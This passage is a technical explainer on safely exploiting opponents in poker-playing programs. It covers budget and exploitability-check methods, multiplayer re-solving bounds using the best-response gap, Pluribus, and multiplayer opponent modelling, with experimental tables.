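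Ganzfried and Sandholm's method needs an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on, which no program has in a large game. Jeary and Turrini replaced the value of the game with v′, the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the program starts from. The budget becomes

new k = k + u − v′,

and the same argument shows that player 1's expected winnings over T games are at least Tv′.

This lowers the guarantee but makes gifts more common, because an opponent now gives a gift whenever it fails to exploit the starting strategy fully. Suppose player 1 starts the coin game with the half-heads blueprint, which guarantees 0.5. If player 2 picks tails, player 1 earns 1 on average and adds 0.5 to its budget. The original rule would never have allowed player 1 to exploit anyone in this game. Adaptation safety also uses the blueprint as its standard, but applies it to each strategy separately, whereas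 here earlier gifts can allow a riskier strategy later.

Jeary and Turrini tested their rule in two enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, playing 1,000 hands against each opponent and repeating every match 40,000 times. The table shows payoffs in pounds per hand, with and without adaptation, for the version with four bet sizes. They computed starting strategies for simplified games with fewer bet sizes and translated them to the full game.

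| Bet sizes in the starting strategy | Worst case, v′ | Random opponent, fixed | Random opponent, adaptive | Baiting opponent, fixed | Baiting opponent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.056 | 0.239 | 0.583 | −0.018 | 0.002 |
| 3 | −0.118 | 0.267 | 0.770 | −0.079 | −0.043 |
| 2 | −0.179 | 0.381 | 0.651 | −0.122 | −0.097 |
| 1 | −0.297 | 0.432 | 0.662 | −0.223 | −0.155 |

Adapting helped in every case, even against the baiting opponent, which lost more in its 100 random hands than it could win back through the trap. But a safe response does not make up for a bad starting strategy. The program that began with one bet size still lost far more to the baiting opponent than the one that began with all four.

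They also tested a cautious variant that saves its whole budget for the end of the match. Starting from all four bet sizes, it lost 0.029 to the baiting opponent, more than the fixed strategy did. The opponent had stopped making its early mistakes by the time the variant was ready to exploit them.

### Acting only on established habits

A budget limits how much player 1 can lose if the model is wrong, but player 1 also wants to avoid acting on chance patterns in the data. One early proposal, *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (2011), represents the opponent by a set of strategies that contains the true one with high probability. Player 1's expected payoff is then safe only with high probability.

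Li and Huang separate the two problems. Their program uses statistics to decide what to exploit, and an exact calculation to decide whether the resulting strategy is safe enough to play. In Leduc hold'em it works as follows:

1. **Grouping.** The program sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups, according to the betting round, the card or strength of the hand, and whether the opponent faces a raise. If the cards stay hidden, it divides the observation among the hands the opponent might have held. For each group, it knows how often an equilibrium player would take each action.
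2. **Detection.** It puts a confidence interval around the observed frequency of each action. It flags a habit only if the whole interval lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
3. **A cautious model.** The model is the equilibrium strategy, changed only where there is a flag, and only by the smallest amount the interval allows. If an equilibrium player would call 40% of the time and the interval runs from 55% to 75%, the model calls 15 points more often than equilibrium, not 25.
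4. **Candidate responses.** The program computes a data-biased response to the model, choosing from seven levels of trust p between 0 and 0.9.
5. **The check.** It calculates the candidate's exact exploitability and discards the candidate if the result is above the limit, usually 0.15 chips per hand.

After hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 of an 800-hand match, the program checks its current level of trust against the updated model and lowers it if necessary. If the level doesn't need lowering, the program tries up to two higher levels. Between these checks it plays the last strategy that passed, unchanged.

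An ordinary 95% interval would not do for the second step, because it is meant to be used once. A program that keeps checking will sooner or later find an interval that misses the true frequency. Li and Huang use confidence sequences, which are wide enough to contain the true frequency at every moment of the match with the stated probability. After n observations, their main version extends on each side of the observed frequency by

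1.7 × √(m × (ln ln 2m + 0.72 ln(5.2/α))) / n, with m = n/4,

where α is the permitted chance of error. They share a total chance of 5% among the 30 frequencies they monitor.

This standard takes many games to meet. In the coin game, with α at 5% and heads in 80% of the picks, the interval after ten games extends 53 points on each side, which is too wide to be much use. The whole interval lies above 2/3 only after about 200 games, and it clears the ten-point margin as well only after about 3,500.

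### A guarantee that does not depend on the model

Let B be the exploitability that the program calculates for the strategy σ₁ it is about to play. For any opponent strategy σ₂,

u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ min over all opponent strategies of u₁(σ₁, ·) = v − B

v − B ≥ v − 0.15, because the program plays σ₁ only if B ≤ 0.15.

The opponent model does not appear in either line, and the bound holds even if the opponent knows σ₁ and changes strategy after every hand. The only correction is to add any error in the program's estimate of v, the value of the game, to the limit.

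Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee is stronger over a whole match. Their program can risk only what it has gained from the opponent's gifts, and that can run out. Li and Huang's program may risk 0.15 chips on every hand regardless of earlier play, or 120 chips over 800 hands, but it can start exploiting an opponent who has given no gifts.

### Results against 24 opponents

Li and Huang tested the program against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em. Twelve played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve deviated slightly at many decisions. The table gives the average gain over the last fifth of the match, in chips per hand.

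| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not reported |
| Even mixture of best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Response with fixed trust, p = 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The all-or-nothing rule plays an equilibrium strategy and tests a suspected weakness in one hand out of ten. It switches to a full best response only when the winnings from these tests prove that the weakness is real. Against three opponents, it never switched and lost money on the tests.

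Li and Huang's program gained six times as much as this rule, but only 8% more than the response with fixed trust, which also stayed below the limit. The fixed response did so partly by luck, because nothing in its design enforces the limit. With p = 0.7, it reached an exploitability of 0.248 in a smaller test. The even mixture earned slightly more than Li and Huang's program, but with almost 14 times the permitted risk.

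The average also combines very different results for the two kinds of opponent. The response with fixed trust gained 0.370 against opponents with isolated blunders but only 0.017 against those with many small deviations. Li and Huang's program found something to exploit in just two of the twelve opponents with many small deviations.

To test the guarantee, Li and Huang built an opponent that shows a strong bias until the program begins to exploit it and then plays a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand. Without the limit, the program lost an average of 1.25, and more than 3 on some hands. Another opponent played a best response from the start and recalculated it whenever the program changed strategy. It won exactly what the check had predicted, at most 0.063 chips on any hand. They ran such tests for 12,000 hands in each of three games and found no expected loss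 above the calculated limit, allowing 0.005 for rounding.

### The price of waiting for proof

Detecting a small habit in an opponent's play takes many hands. If an equilibrium player would take some action 10% of the time and the opponent takes it 28% of the time, the program needs roughly 1,000 observations in that group to confirm the difference. An 800-hand match provides between 40 and 155 observations per group.

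Longer matches help the program find flaws to exploit. With a version of the test better suited to large samples, it found something to exploit in one of the twelve subtly flawed opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In Leduc hold'em with five card ranks, the counts at those points were zero, one and four. Few matches between people last that long, and an opponent who does play 5,000 hands may well change strategy during the match.

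Even a large mistake can stay hidden if play seldom reaches it. Li and Huang built three opponents for the five-rank game that blundered only when they held a pair and faced a bet. A best response would have won at least 1.3 chips per hand from each. The program gained nothing in 800 hands because its equilibrium play rarely led to that situation. Ganzfried's condition for consistency reflects the same problem, since a player who does not look for mistakes may never collect evidence of them.

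### Why the check does not work in large games

In Leduc hold'em, finding the exact best response to a candidate strategy takes three milliseconds. No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ information sets, too many for any program to search in full. Jeary and Turrini's rule is also hard to apply in a game that large, because it compares the worst case of each new strategy with the budget, and finding that worst case requires computing a best response.

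Local best response and CDBR are tests that work in large games, but they cannot replace this check, because they give only a lower bound on exploitability and a guarantee needs an upper bound. A program that searches during play also has no complete strategy to check beforehand, since it computes each part only when play gets there. Li and Huang name reliable approximate checks as a main direction for future work. Until someone finds one, a program for a large game has to rely on bounds that follow from how it constructs its response, such as the one for CDRNR, and these bounds include errors in values and solutions.

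## Do the guarantees survive with three or more players?

All the guarantees so far assume two players, one of whom wins exactly what the other loses. Re-solving is safe because it stops player 2 from earning more than before, so player 1 loses no more than before. With a third player, player 1 can lose money to either opponent, and one opponent can lose to the other without player 1 winning anything.

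The problem appears in the coin game if a third player, who makes no choices, pays player 1's winnings. Player 2 then has nothing at stake, so every strategy is a best response for player 2, and the game has many equilibria. In one, both players always pick heads and player 1 earns 1; in another, both always pick tails and player 1 earns 2. If player 1 follows the first equilibrium and player 2 follows the second, player 1 earns nothing, although both are playing equilibrium strategies.

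Player 1 can still guarantee 2/3 by picking heads two times in three. This is the maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. In two-player zero-sum games every maximin strategy is also an equilibrium strategy, but with more players the two can differ. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, finds neither satisfactory. An equilibrium strategy can earn arbitrarily little if the other players don't play their equilibrium strategies, and a maximin strategy is usually far too cautious, because it assumes that opponents will hurt player 1 even when this lowers their own payoffs.

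The same thing happens in poker. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a family of equilibria for a four-card version of the game. In these equilibria, player 2 loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per hand. By betting its weakest cards up to a quarter of the time, player 2 can shift as much as 1/96 of a chip from player 1 to player 3 without losing more itself or leaving equilibrium. But if players 2 and 3 take their strategies from different equilibria in the family, player 2 may lose 1/32 instead of 1/48.

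### Pluribus

Equilibria are also hard to find in these games, and CFR is no longer guaranteed to converge to one. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) therefore set the practical goal of consistently beating strong human players. Their program, Pluribus, plays six-player no-limit hold'em.

Pluribus learned its blueprint by playing against copies of itself, using a sampled form of CFR. This took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. Pluribus normally follows the blueprint in the first betting round and searches in every later one. If more than two players remain at the start of the second round, the search looks ahead only to the end of that round or until after the second raise, whichever comes first. Searches in later rounds look ahead to the end of the game.

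At the depth limit, every remaining player, including Pluribus, chooses among four strategies for the rest of the game. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one type of action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one.

Pluribus's search is a form of unsafe solving, which has no safety guarantee even with two players. It assumes that each opponent has played Pluribus's own strategy. Brown and Sandholm chose it because careful unsafe search tends to win more in direct play. It is also about four times faster, because it can ignore hands that a player would already have folded. To limit the danger, Pluribus always searches from the start of the current betting round, so that within the search, opponents can change the choices they have already made in that round.

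Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals in two formats. In the first, one copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five people at a time, drawn from 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. After a correction for luck, Pluribus won 47.7 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25.0. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which could not collude. The two lost an average of 32.7 mbb/g, with a standard error of 14.9.

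Both results are significant at the 95% level in the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used. The size of the first win is very uncertain, because a two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97. The first match was also a partial test of exploitability, because Pluribus never adapted to its opponents and the professionals, who knew which player was the program, had 12 days to look for weaknesses. But Brown and Sandholm know of no strong theoretical guarantee for their methods outside two-player zero-sum games.

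### The best-response gap

The first safety theorem for re-solving among three or more independent players appeared in November 2026. Earlier guarantees required the players to form teams or to follow a correlated plan. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, replace exploitability with the best-response gap, which measures a whole list of strategies σ, one for each player. For each player, they calculate how much that player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else stays put. The gap is the largest of these gains:

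gap of σ = max over players p of [p's best-response payoff against the others − p's payoff under σ].

Suppose both players in the original coin game pick heads half the time. Player 1 earns 0.75 but could earn 1 by always picking tails. Player 2 loses 0.75 but could lose only 0.5 by always picking heads. Each could gain 0.25, so the gap is 0.25, whereas in an equilibrium it is zero.

Now suppose one player re-solves a subgame and changes only its own strategy there. The theorem is

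gap after ≤ gap before + A + ε + ΣM + Θ.

The four added terms are:

- **A, the uncollected value.** This is how much the searching player could have gained inside the subgame if the others had kept to the blueprint.
- **ε, the solving error.** This is the part of A that the new strategy still fails to collect.
- **ΣM, the opponents' margin deficits.** For each opponent, M measures how much more it could earn by best responding in the subgame than the blueprint gave it. Information sets count in proportion to how likely chance and the other players are to lead there.
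- **Θ, the structural tax.** This limits how much the total payoff of all players can change. It is zero whenever the total is constant, as in poker without a fee to the house.

The terms come from the ways an opponent's available gain can grow. In a game with a constant total payoff, there are two. Its best-response payoff may rise, which adds at most its own M. Its actual payoff may also fall, in which case the other players receive what it loses. The searching player receives A − ε, and each remaining opponent receives at most its own M. If the total can change, Θ covers the difference. The searching player's own available gain can grow by at most ε.

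A larger gap does not always mean that the searching player is worse off. Li and Huang give a two-player example in which player 2 can quit and win 1 from player 1, or play on. If player 2 plays on, player 1 chooses between a draw and winning 1. In the blueprint, player 2 plays on and player 1 chooses the draw, so either player could gain 1 by switching. With search, player 1 takes the win instead. Player 2 now loses 1 and could gain 2 by quitting, so the gap doubles. But player 1's strategy is no more exploitable than before, because its worst case is still that player 2 quits.

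### Harm that the victim's margin does not show

With three players, a strategy can become riskier even if the harmed player's margin stays the same. In Li and Huang's example, player 1 chooses between A and B, and player 2 chooses at the same time whether to stay or leave. Player 3 makes no choice.

| Choices | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Player 3 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
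| A, leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, stay | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B, leave | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the blueprint, player 1 plays A and player 2 stays, and the gap is zero. When player 2 stays, B earns player 1 the same as A, so a search may return B. Player 2 then loses 1 to player 3 and could avoid the loss by leaving, so the gap rises to 1.

Player 2's margin is zero, because its best response to B earns 0, the same as under the blueprint. In a two-player game, this would prove that player 1 was safe. Here, player 1's worst case has fallen from 0 to −1, because player 2 can leave and make player 1 lose 1 to player 3. This loss shows up only in player 3's margin, which is −1. The theorem therefore has to use the sum of all the opponents' deficits, which in this example equals the increase in the gap.

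### Why the standard gadget weights positions wrongly

The re-solving gadget weights each hidden position only by the probability of the chance events and the searching player's earlier choices that led to it. With three players, these weights are wrong because they leave out the other opponent's choices.

Suppose player 3 is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, always bets the strong one and bets the weak one 20% of the time. After a bet, player 2 should expect a strong hand five times in six. The gadget deals strong and weak hands equally often, so player 2 seems to face weaker hands than it does. Continuing can then look better than the stored value even if player 1 has changed nothing. In one game Li and Huang constructed, the blueprint had a gap of only 0.0014, but the gadget gave margins of −0.46 and −0.74 at single information sets with no change of strategy.

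Weighting the possible deals by every player's earlier choices, as Pluribus does, brings back the problem of unsafe solving, because it treats an opponent's own past choices as fixed. Player 2 needs weights that include player 3's choices but not its own, and player 3 needs the reverse, so no single set of weights works for both. Li and Huang therefore check the new strategy after the search. They compute one exact best response for each opponent inside the subgame and use a sharper form of the theorem to bound the increase in the gap. If the bound exceeds a set tolerance, the program keeps its blueprint.

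### How often search did harm

Li and Huang tested the check in three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, with blueprints of varying quality. They counted a new strategy as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes, and also set the tolerance to 0.02 antes. The table covers 56 new strategies per method in Kuhn poker and 540 in Leduc.

| Game and method | Harmful | Accepted by the check |
|---|---|---|
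| Kuhn, best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% |
| Kuhn, standard gadget | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn, gadget weighted by all players' choices | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc, best response to the blueprint | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc, standard gadget | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc, gadget weighted by all players' choices | 2% | 87% |

The check accepted no harmful strategy, as the theorem requires, but it also rejected many harmless ones. With the standard gadget in Kuhn poker, 71% of the new strategies were harmless but only 41% passed. A cruder remedy in Kuhn poker was to move only a quarter of the way from the blueprint to the new strategy, which cut the share of harmful results from 29% to 2%.

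They then repeated the Kuhn test with up to six players. These are the results for the standard gadget, with median times.

| Players | Harmful | Accepted | Time to re-solve | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 0.34 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 4 | 57% | 43% | 9.8 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 5 | 0% | 56% | 5 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| 6 | 36% | 64% | 171 minutes | 26 seconds |

The percentages are rough because the experiment had only 96 new strategies across three methods and four numbers of players. The check adds little to the time a search takes, but in games this small it saves almost no time compared with calculating the gap of the full game, which took 32 seconds with six players. It saves more time when the subgame is a small part of the game. When Li and Huang enlarged only the rest of the game, the check still took 2 milliseconds, while the full calculation rose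 from 2 milliseconds to 145.

Li and Huang suggest adding the check to programs like Pluribus, but their theorem covers only subgames that run to the end of the game, and Pluribus's search in the second betting round often stops earlier. They describe depth-limited search as the main open problem, because an opponent's best response might use a continuation that the values at the depth limit do not account for.

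The theorem is also a guarantee about refining a blueprint, and it limits what one player could gain by deviating while all the others follow the program's strategies. Real opponents may play quite differently, and several may deviate at once, so the theorem does not set a minimum for what the searching player will earn.

### Exploiting several opponents

There appears to be no comparable guarantee for exploiting modelled opponents in a game with three or more players, although computing the response is comparatively easy. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that once every opponent has a fixed model, finding a best response is a single-player problem, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

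Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, used this approach in three-player Kuhn poker. Their program keeps six models, one for each opponent in each of the three seating arrangements. It plays an equilibrium strategy while it gathers observations, then switches to a best response to the models. It won significantly more than every other program in the test, including some that played exact equilibrium strategies. But the method doesn't limit the program's losses after the switch if the models are wrong.

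Ganzfried's safe equilibrium is the concept most similar to the restricted Nash response. Each opponent tries to minimise player 1's payoff with a chosen probability and otherwise plays a best response to everyone else's strategy. If models of the opponents are available, they can replace the hostile behaviour. Ganzfried proved that a safe equilibrium always exists, but not that it limits player 1's losses. It is also at least as hard to compute as an ordinary equilibrium. With three players, his exact algorithm averaged 0.2 seconds for three strategies per player and almost eight minutes for five. He tested speed and accuracy on random payoff tables but did not try to exploit modelled opponents.

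The two-player bounds do not carry over to three or more players because they depend on the value of the game. The bound for a restricted Nash response relies on an equilibrium strategy that earns at least this value whatever the opponent does, and with three players such a strategy may not exist. The exploitability check that Li and Huang use in two-player Leduc hold'em also compares each response with the value of the game.

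A program could recover these bounds by treating all its opponents as a single adversary who sees all their cards and wants only to make player 1 lose. The game then has two sides again, and player 1 can guarantee at least its value. But this is even more pessimistic than ordinary maximin play, because it assumes the opponents share their hidden information as well as their aim.
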